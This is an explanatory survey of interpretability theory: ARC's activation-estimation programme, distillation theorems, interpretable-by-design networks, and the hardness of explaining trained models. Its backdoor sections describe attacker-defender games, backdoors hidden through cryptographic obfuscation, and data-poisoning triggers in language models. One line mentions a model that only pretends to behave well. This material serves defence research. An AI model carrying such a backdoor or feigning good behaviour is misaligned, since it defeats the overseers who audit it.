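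*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), one of the stronger published entries, runs the network on a fixed set of evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Other teams used layer-by-layer calculations like ARC's to make sampling more efficient, for example by identifying neurons that are almost always off.

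This shows that ARC's own method, at that width and on untrained networks, had lost most of its advantage at depths far below a frontier model's. It does not show that sampling is better at depth, because the top leaderboard entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published ones, and their designers had not described how those entries worked.

### Forty bits of surprise

The cumulant method is not designed for the structure that training creates. Low-order cumulants are enough for wide random networks, but in a trained network a few specific high-order ones may matter most. ARC first tried to solve this problem for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. By late 2025, its researchers believed they could build the necessary explanation alongside gradient descent, but they could not yet use it efficiently. The estimate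 is the sum of an infinite series, and they could approximate that sum fast enough only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that take a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these that ARC analyses has 10 parameters and only has to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the network is right as long as a particular coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. That mismatch produces an error rate of about 1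 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which matches the observed rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether an analysis like this is complete. The method measures the surprise of each fact that the analysis checks in bits and adds these up. A fact that would hold by chance one time in two adds one bit, and a fact that would hold one time in 2,048 adds 11. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the analysis.

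| What the analysis of the 10-parameter network relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in each of two regions | 22 |
| Accuracy still unexplained | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. For instance, picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random candidates is 40 bits of optimisation and can be expected to produce a coincidence of about 40 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible for this network but has not directly measured how much optimisation training applied.

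Checking every region separately would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the work. Its method was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the model.

The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number before the latest, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. They used the idea to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not deduce the 95.3% accuracy from the weights as efficiently as they could measure it by sampling.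 ARC would regard doing so as a major breakthrough.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still described explaining the AlgZoo models as a huge milestone to aim for. A commenter there reported calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the result agrees with a sampled estimate to six decimal places, which suggests the calculation used the same samples.

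A network of this size takes very little compute to train, compared with the effort spent on explaining it. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because people did most of that analysis by hand, and the conjecture is about an explaining algorithm that nobody has written yet.

### Where the programme could fail

The matching sampling principle requires a "mechanistic" method, but ARC admits that it has no formal definition of the term. Without that requirement, sampling itself would satisfy the principle, because it meets the other two conditions by definition, without any explanation of the network. Researchers therefore have to judge which methods count as mechanistic. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, though it says this is not entirely correct. The contest entry with evenly spread inputs shows the difficulty, because it involves no randomness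 but still assumes that the inputs it has not tried resemble the ones it has, which is what ARC wants to rule out. Until someone defines the term, nobody can prove or refute the principle, although researchers can still test particular algorithms against sampling.

Matolcsi's main worry is about facts from outside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, and no analysis of its weights will explain that history, so an explanation has to assume some facts. But if the explanation may also assume that the model behaves well whenever asked, it offers no protection against a model that is only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

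A related objection is that explaining more than the model knows can take arbitrarily more computation than training it. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but have no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its whole compute budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity. Matolcsi also notes the practical problem that a company may build new products on a model it trained years earlier, when no explaining algorithm was running.

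Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plans had changed. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent. Only facts about outside data are taken as given, preferably simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack." A claim like "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The search also doesn't have to choose which details to explain, because the explanation covers the learned structure and the estimator handles the rest with its own computing time.

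This plan is clearer, but it sets a higher standard for the part that ARC has not yet managed. The AlgZoo tasks are purely computational and involve no outside facts, yet ARC's researchers still could not fully explain the 432-parameter network. In its 2026 overview, ARC says that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into something an estimator can use, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. Matolcsi gives the full programme almost no chance of success. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving the programme's most ambitious goals before AI systems make ARC's own work obsolete. He thinks if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

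## Theorems that compare learning a function with inspecting it

The comparisons so far put a theorem about training next to a theorem about interpretation, though the two problems start from different inputs. A few papers study both tasks within a single formal model. One party has to work out an unknown function from examples of its behaviour, while another has a program that computes the function and can read the code as well as run it. These papers examine how much computation the second party saves by having the code.

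Theorists model learning from examples as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm receives random inputs, each with the unknown function's answer. With high probability, it must produce a function that is wrong on at most a small share ε of inputs drawn in the same way. It must do this for every function in some class, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

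### Turning a network into a decision tree

In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) keeps this definition but also gives the algorithm a trained network that computes the function. Distillation means converting that network into a simpler kind of model, such as a decision tree, that gives nearly the same answers. Distillation is never harder than learning the simpler model from examples, because the algorithm can use the network to label examples, and it is sometimes far easier.

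Suppose a network reads 1,000 yes-or-no features, but only five affect its output. Theorists conjecture that finding those five from noisy random examples takes on the order of 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, operations. Someone who has the network can instead take two inputs with different outputs and search the features on which the inputs differ, using the same halving method that finds a quasi-minimal circuit. About ten runs of the network isolate one feature that matters. Finding the other four and trying all 32 settings of the five takes a few hundred runs.

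This method only runs the network, without looking inside it. That is not enough for decision trees, where the problem is still NP-hard, so Boix-Adserà also uses the values of the neurons and assumes the linear representation hypothesis. For example, a tree might test an applicant's credit record and then, if the record is bad, their savings. Its intermediate steps include "bad record" and "bad record and no savings". Under the hypothesis, for every such step, some weighted sum of the neurons' values equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, and the weights are not too large. There is a good deal of evidence that trained networks represent many meaningful features in roughly this way.

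The extraction then works as follows:

1. For each single condition, such as "bad record", try to fit a weighted sum of neuron values to it.
2. Keep the conditions that fit, extend each by one more condition, and test the longer combinations. Repeat down to the depth of the tree.
3. Measure how each surviving combination relates to the network's output, and assemble the best tree from them.

The search stays manageable because the neurons can represent only a limited number of combinations with small weights. For d features and a tree of depth r, the running time is polynomial in d and 2ʳ. Theorists conjecture that learning such a tree from random examples takes time equal to d raised to a power proportional to r.

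Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees over 100 features. At depth 5, the algorithm tested about 540,000 of about 2.5 billion possible combinations. It recovered four of the five trees with essentially no errors and the fifth with 3% errors. The experiment counted tests, not computing time, so it does not show whether extraction was faster than training in practice.

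Distillation can also need much less data. If the simpler kind of model can match the network to any desired accuracy, then ln(1/δ)/ε unlabelled inputs are enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, however complicated the models are. For an error of 1% and 99.9% confidence, that is 691 inputs. This bound doesn't cover computation time, which might be exponential. If the simpler model can only come close, the data needed to find the closest match can be proportional to the number of possible inputs.

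Few networks of interest implement decision trees. Boix-Adserà considers trees almost certainly inadequate for language models, because these memorise too many facts, and suggests distilling them into models that combine a large memory with a sparse circuit. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) recommends distillation as a general way to study trained networks, but notes that the work on trees used only synthetic data.

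*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the theorem to a different target, the graph neural network. In such a network, each point of a graph repeatedly updates its state using its neighbours' states. It can check whether a path of at most two steps connects two points, which no decision tree of polynomial size can do. The original network must again represent the intermediate steps linearly. The running time includes a factor of 2ⁿˡʳ for n points, l rounds of updates and update rules of depth r. With ten points, two rounds and depth three, this factor is already about 10¹⁸. Le and Weber do not claim that the method is practical for large graphs.

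Engineers usually use "distillation" to mean the simpler process of training a small model on a large model's outputs. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) prove that for some simple models this is faster than training on the original labels, because it makes the optimisation easier. The speedup doesn't depend on reading the large model's weights.

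An extracted tree only has to agree with the network on all but a fraction ε of inputs, so a network could match its tree almost perfectly and still do something harmful on one input in a billion.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study rare exceptions of this kind, in work from ARC. They define a game:

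1. The attacker chooses a class member f, such as a particular decision tree, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

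The trigger has to be random. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could choose a function that already had an oddity there and remove it to produce f*. The defender then could not tell which function was the original.

The defender's task is also narrower than auditing a model, because it concerns one given input. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because no efficient audit of the finished network can detect the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022.

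With unlimited computation, defending is about as hard as learning. The difficulty of both depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender wins almost always if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot be sure of winning. To win, the defender relearns the function from examples labelled by the suspect model, predicts the answer on the given input, and checks whether the model's output matches. Each sample must be small enough that it probably misses the altered inputs, so the defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 examples let the defender win at least 98% of the time.

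When computation is limited, the same strategy shows that if an algorithm can learn a class in polynomial time, a defender can protect it in polynomial time. The converse fails, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random answers. Christiano and colleagues build a class of functions from such a table. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, because their outputs follow no pattern. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that differs from f only rarely. Even if the attacker may add a single exception to a function, the defender can find it by reading the function's description.

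The example is contrived, and nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficient to defend but not to learn. Christiano and colleagues suggest shallow logical circuits as a candidate.

### Reading a tree and failing to read a circuit

Decision trees give a more natural example of defence that is faster than learning. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can follow the given input down the tree and flag it if it ends at an unusually deep leaf. This takes as long as running the tree once and needs no examples.

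To see why the defense works, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the alarm goes off when an input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. Each leaf that deep covers at most about one input in a million, so a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching any of them. The trigger is random, so it almost certainly reaches a shallower leaf in the original tree f. If it also reached a shallower leaf in f*, the two leaves together would fix the values of at most 38 features. Since the trees disagree on the trigger, they would also disagree on every input that shares those values, which is at least one input in 275 billion. If the backdoor affects a smaller fraction of inputs than that, the trigger must reach a deep leaf of f* and set off the alarm.

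Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the program reaches its answer. It does not carry over easily to other programs. For example, checking a logical formula for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives each combination at least one time in eight. The rare event becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in a simpler form.

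No efficient defence exists for logical circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation is the technique for scrambling programs that ARC's overview also discusses. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The altered version contains a reduced key that works on every input except the trigger, plus a stored wrong answer for the trigger. After obfuscation, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

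A defender with unlimited computing time would win this game easily, since the attacker has altered only one input out of 2ⁿ. The defender has all the information needed to find the trigger but can't do so in a reasonable time.

### Attackers who only control the data

In this construction, the attacker writes the program directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data can do less. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, training has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by adding training examples.

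Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both sets of models did no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

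Recovering a rule thus takes about as much effort as installing it, but only for a defender who already has labelled triggers, and getting those can be harder. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when an input contained all of several secret strings. A defender who had to search the model for likely triggers needed no extra examples when there were one or two strings. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

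### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, assume that the true answers follow a simple pattern and use it to correct the model's output. Suppose the true answer is a linear function of the input, and the defender doesn't trust the model on one input. They can pick two random points on a line through that input and extrapolate from the model's outputs there. If the model outputs 18 at four steps along the line and 20 at five steps, the answer at the suspect input should be 10. If the attacker has corrupted the model's outputs on only a few inputs, the random points are unlikely to be among them. The defender can also repeat the process and take the median.

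The number of runs does not depend on the number of features, and the defender needs no new labelled data. Learning the linear function from scratch takes at least as many examples as there are features, up to a constant factor. However, with n features, the basic method can multiply errors by about n. If the model had output 19 instead of 18, the estimate would have been 15 instead of 10.

This defence works however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, because it doesn't involve examining the code. But it requires the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another simple form, and there is no known way to do the same for the tasks language models perform.

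### Structure and concealment

The computation needed to learn a function from examples depends on the function and the inputs, but not on how the function is written. The computation needed to inspect it depends on all three. Inspection takes less computation than learning when the code exposes useful structure, such as the depth of a leaf or neurons that represent each step of a decision tree. Obfuscating the code removes this advantage. A defender could no longer check the depth of the leaves in an obfuscated small decision tree, but could still run the program on chosen inputs and relearn the tree, because efficient algorithms for this exist when inputs are uniformly random. Obfuscation makes defence infeasible only for classes of functions that are also infeasible to learn.

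Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though they find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. Knowing how a program was built can reveal what it hides, which is why ARC wants its explaining algorithm to follow the training process. In the circuit construction, for example, a defender with the original secret key could compute the correct answer for the trigger and see that the stored answer was wrong.

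## The proposal to train networks that are cheap to interpret

A small decision tree is easy to inspect because its structure is visible. Developers could try to train neural networks with similarly visible structure, instead of training whatever performs best and looking for explanations afterwards. The hardness theorems don't rule this out, because an interpretation method would only have to work on the restricted family of networks that developers choose to train.

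### One small network per feature

A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input feature. Each network reads only its own feature and outputs a number, and the model adds these numbers to a constant:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A bank might approve anyone whose score is at least zero. The network for income can produce any curve, such as one that rises steeply up to some salary and then levels off, and an analyst can plot that curve.

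*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient reason for such a model's decision. Suppose an approved applicant scores 10 points above the approval threshold, and changing each of the five features to its worst value would lower the score by 2, 2, 3, 6 and 9. If the three features with the smallest drops are free to vary, the score falls by at most 7 and the approval stands. Freeing a fourth could lower the score by at least 13, so the other two features are the smallest sufficient reason. A greedy search that happened to free the feature whose drop is 9 first could free no others, and would return a reason with four features.

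The exact worst value is hard to compute when the curve comes from a neural network, so the algorithm uses verification queries. A query might check, for example, whether the income network's output ever falls below 1.5, and each result halves the range where the worst value could lie. Once these ranges are narrow enough to rank the features, a binary search finds how many the algorithm can free. The number of queries grows at most linearly with the size of the model, whereas for general networks it grows exponentially in the worst case. Most queries involve only a tiny network with one input.

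On a breast cancer dataset, the reasons had 4 features on average and took 36 seconds to find, while a greedy search took 635 seconds and returned about 17 features. On a dataset of home-equity loans, the reasons had 5.6 features instead of 15.6, but took about twice as long to find. Bassan and colleagues tried replacing each query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the curve, which took only 5 to 7 seconds. But sampling can miss a narrow dip even in a function of one variable, and on two datasets a verification program could confirm only 31% and 25% of the resulting reasons.

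### When features interact

Adding up separate contributions is a severe restriction. No additive model can reproduce the bank network from the earlier section, which approves anyone with both a high income and a clean record, or both savings and a guarantor. Compare two pairs of applicants, none of whom applied online:

- The network approves one applicant who has only the income and the record, and another who has only the savings and the guarantor.
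- It refuses one who has only the income and the savings, and another who has only the record and the guarantor.

Each of the four features is present once and absent once in each pair. In an additive model, the two approved scores would therefore have the same sum as the two refused scores. This is impossible because approved scores are at least zero and refused scores are below zero.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the obvious remedy, allowing terms that depend on several features at once, can bring back all of the difficulty. For some fixed number of features per term, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ2p-hard, as it is for general networks. The 17-node network built from a logical formula suggests why. It adds up one term per clause, and each term depends on at most three variables, so a sum of three-feature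 terms can already encode a formula. A variable can appear in many clauses, and the value that is worst for one term may be best for another, in which case the worst total is no longer the sum of the worst terms.

So a developer cannot in general relax additivity a little and keep the guarantee, but more specific structure can preserve it. If the features fall into small groups and interact only within a group, an algorithm can treat each group as a single feature, and the number of solver calls is again linear. The bank's network has this structure, with income and record in one group and savings and guarantor in another.

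Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine tabular datasets, using terms with at most two features. Compared with models that had a term for every pair of features, the grouped models were about one percentage point less accurate on two datasets and at least as accurate on the other seven. On the home-equity data, the smallest reasons contained 21% of the features on average, while those found by a greedy search contained 55%. On a bike-rental dataset, allowing four features per term and groups of up to six raised accuracy from 91.6% to about 93%, but made the search much harder. A language model seems unlikely to fit this pattern, since the meaning of almost any word can depend on almost any other.

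Refaeli and colleagues' other remedy is a stricter kind of reason, which must hold even if a shared feature could have a different value in each term. Suppose one term is −2 when a feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another is 3 when the feature is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, so the feature doesn't matter. But if the feature could differ between the terms, both could be −2 and the total could be −4, so the stricter reason has to include the feature. These reasons are always valid and take a linear number of rounds of solver calls to find, but they can be larger than necessary. They had the smallest average size on only four of the nine datasets.

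All of these experiments let the free features vary only within a limited range around their original values, which makes small reasons easier to get. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the grouped models' reasons averaged about half a feature, so at least half of them must have been empty. An empty reason means that no change within the range can alter the decision, so a doctor would learn from it that the diagnosis is stable, but not what it is based on.

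### Which questions become easier

Even an additive model without interactions is easier to explain only for some questions. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares models whose features take a few fixed values with models whose features are continuous. For continuous features, the difficulty also depends on whether the model's curves come from neural networks or from splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces.

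| Question | Additive, few values per feature | Additive, continuous, splines | Additive, continuous, networks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | in P | in P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | in P | in P | coNP-hard, but believed easier than Σ2p | Σ2p-complete |
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | in P | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
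| Is this feature irrelevant to every decision? | coNP-complete | in P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| How many completions keep the decision? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If each of 20 features has ten possible values, an algorithm can find every feature's worst value with 200 evaluations, instead of trying 10²⁰ combinations. For splines, it can find the lowest point by algebra. A neural network with a single continuous input can have a curve so complicated that finding its lowest point is hard in the worst case. The linear bound above therefore counts queries, each of which could in principle take exponential time, although the networks involved are small.

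Irrelevance, by contrast, is easier to check when features are continuous. Suppose two features each contribute 0 or 10 points, a third contributes 0 or 1, and approval takes 10 points. The third feature never matters, because the other two can only total 0, 10 or 20, but confirming this in general requires checking which totals the other features can reach. If the first feature could contribute any amount up to 10, someone might have 9.5 points from the first two, and the third feature would decide the outcome. So with continuous features, it is enough to check whether the feature's own curve is flat.

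A bank could apply these results by sorting incomes into ten bands before training, which would put its model in the easiest column for the first three questions. Counting completions also becomes manageable with such features if the bank rounds the model's coefficients coarsely enough.

### Networks that output their own reasons

Additive models are mostly used on tables of data. For images and text, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, keep the usual architecture and change the training. Their networks output a decision and a score between 0 and 1 for every input feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason for the decision. During training, each example goes through the network a second time with the features outside the reason altered. The loss increases if the decision changes, and also with the size of the reason. For images, an attack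 program looks for the small alterations most likely to change the decision.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the reasons covered 0.46% of the image on average. Anchors, an older method that searches for reasons after training, needed 20% of the image. It took about two minutes per image, while the new networks took about a ten-thousandth of a second. Accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet, by about 2% on a set of small images and by less than 1% on two language tasks, and rose slightly on handwritten digits. Training took about twice as much computation as usual, or more when it included the attacks.

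These networks avoid the computationally intensive search by learning to guess the reason, so the reason is not guaranteed to be sufficient or the smallest possible. On ImageNet, attacking the pixels outside the reason changed the decision in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for Anchors' much larger reasons. A different alteration might still have changed the decision in cases where the attack failed.

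### Transformers with very few connections

The most ambitious attempt to build readable structure into networks focuses on circuits in language models. These models are transformers, which alternate multi-layer perceptrons with attention layers that copy information from earlier words to later ones. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all of the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they used an optimiser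 to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it with all other components frozen at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another detects which kind it is, and an attention layer copies the kind to the end of the string. A different circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model did make them, which is good evidence that they had understood something real. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to work out, and the researchers chose the three tasks because their circuits looked simple.

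The circuits may still misrepresent the model. The optimiser selects circuits for doing the task well, not for matching the full network's output, so a circuit could succeed by a route that the network doesn't use. Deleting the circuits badly damages performance, which shows that the network needs those parts but not that it uses them as the circuit suggests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the components outside the circuit take values from other inputs instead of being fixed at their averages. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' computations.

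Most individual weights also remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

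### What the sparsity costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense model, both to train and to run, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even a specialised chip could not close the gap, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and regards the need to pretrain special models as a drawback of the method.

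*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations when training data are limited. But that work was about efficiency, not readable circuits, and the reduction in operations may not shorten training on chips that perform scattered operations slowly.

A milder restriction is to limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each perceptron layer can be active at a time. They had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of the sparse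 model's predictions. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model, which is far less than a factor of 100. However, each of these circuits explains only one prediction, and the circuits don't break the attention layers into smaller parts.

Developers do not build the most capable systems in any of these ways, and Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never be among them. It is less clear whether the extra computation these models need, relative to ordinary ones, grows with scale. In their experiments, widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits. But they could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists that limit and the extra computation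 as unsolved problems.

### A readable stand-in for a dense model

A sparse model might be useful even if it doesn't replace the dense one. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that sparse and dense models may sometimes use similar mechanisms, though different mechanisms can fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues hope to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3 and use it to learn what to look for in frontier systems.

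They also tried linking the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the neurons' values in both directions. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards producing the dense model's usual output when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. A researcher can then find a meaningful component in the sparse model, change its value, and carry the change across to the dense model.

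In a four-layer test, when the researchers changed the component for the type of quotation mark from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a component that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both components were hand-picked and the models were small, so these results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

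For a frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow range of text, such as text that involves deception, because covering all text would take too much compute. Developers would then have to know in advance which text brings out the behaviour that worries them. The stand-in can also differ from the dense model on rare inputs, just as a distilled decision tree can differ from the model it was distilled from.

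## Whether trained networks are as hard to interpret as the worst case

The hardness theorems about circuits and explanations show that, unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some network. The proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode a logic puzzle or a list of who knows whom. Trained networks get their weights from gradient descent, which may never produce anything like the networks in the proofs. The theorems therefore don't rule out that circuits are easy to find in trained networks, and whether they are is an empirical question.

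### When a typical instance is easy

Typical instances of a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy or hard. One such problem is finding a clique, which is what finding a small circuit in the clique network amounts to. If a coin toss decides whether each pair in a group of 1,000 people know each other, each person has about 500 acquaintances, give or take 16. If 200 of them are then made into a clique, so that they all know one another, those 200 have about 600 acquaintances each, and sorting everyone by number of acquaintances reveals nearly all of them.

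If we had picked only 20 people, they would have about 510 acquaintances each, and the extra ten would be too few to stand out from the random variation. Theorists conjecture that in large groups no efficient algorithm can find a hidden clique much smaller than the square root of the group's size, which here is about 32. The large clique is easy to find because it leaves a trace in a statistic that is quick to compute. In a trained network, that trace might be an unusually strong activation, or a large change in the output when someone deletes a neuron.

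A network's wiring also affects how hard it is to interpret. In the clique network for a random group, each person's neuron feeds about 500 pair neurons, so keeping one person affects the value of keeping hundreds of others. If every neuron fed only one other neuron, a program could start with the neurons nearest the input and record the highest and lowest value each can reach with a circuit of one neuron, two neurons, and so on. Separate branches would never share a neuron, so the program could combine their records without conflict. It would find the smallest circuit for one input in a network of 1,000 neurons in something like a million steps. Dense networks are not wired like this, but a similar method might work if a network's behaviour on each input runs through a few strong and mostly separate connections.

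### Noisy weights and puzzles in the prompt

The networks in the proofs may be hard to interpret only because someone set their weights so exactly. Small changes can make some hard problems easy. For example, the simplex method for linear programming takes exponentially many steps on specially built problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that it runs fast on average after small random changes to any problem.

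Verification remains hard after very small changes to the weights and biases. One example is the 17-node network built from a formula with two clauses. For any formula of that size, the network's highest output is 2 if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most 1 otherwise. Changing every weight and bias by up to 0.003 moves the output by less than 0.4 on any input with values between 0 and 1, so an output above 1.5 still means that the formula is satisfiable. Networks built from larger formulas tolerate less noise, but the tolerance shrinks only in proportion to the number of clauses. An algorithm that could quickly verify most noisy copies of these networks would therefore solve SAT, since one could build the network, add the noise and run the algorithm.

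This argument shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on perfectly tuned weights. However, it covers only noise far smaller than the changes training makes, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would ever produce such a network.

With a capable model, the puzzle may be in the prompt rather than the weights. Suppose a language model can reliably check whether an assignment satisfies a formula, however long the two are. If the prompt starts with a formula and leaves the assignment blank, deciding whether any way of filling in the blank makes the model answer "yes" is SAT. Deciding whether the formula alone guarantees the answer "no", which would make it a sufficient reason for that answer, is coNP-hard. The model's weights could come from ordinary training. Real models make mistakes and have limited prompts, so this is an idealisation, but it suggests that the more a model can do, the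 more questions about its possible outputs will be hard. This argument does not establish how hard it is to find the circuit behind one particular answer.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It describes an experiment on a copy of BERT, a language model, with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than guessing.

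The correlations come from testing many components at once. Among 1,000 useless components, about 50 will pass a 5% test by chance, and a standard statistical correction removes most of them. The classifier's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still produces different activations for "awful" and "wonderful". A classifier can learn to tell them apart even though the network doesn't use the difference.

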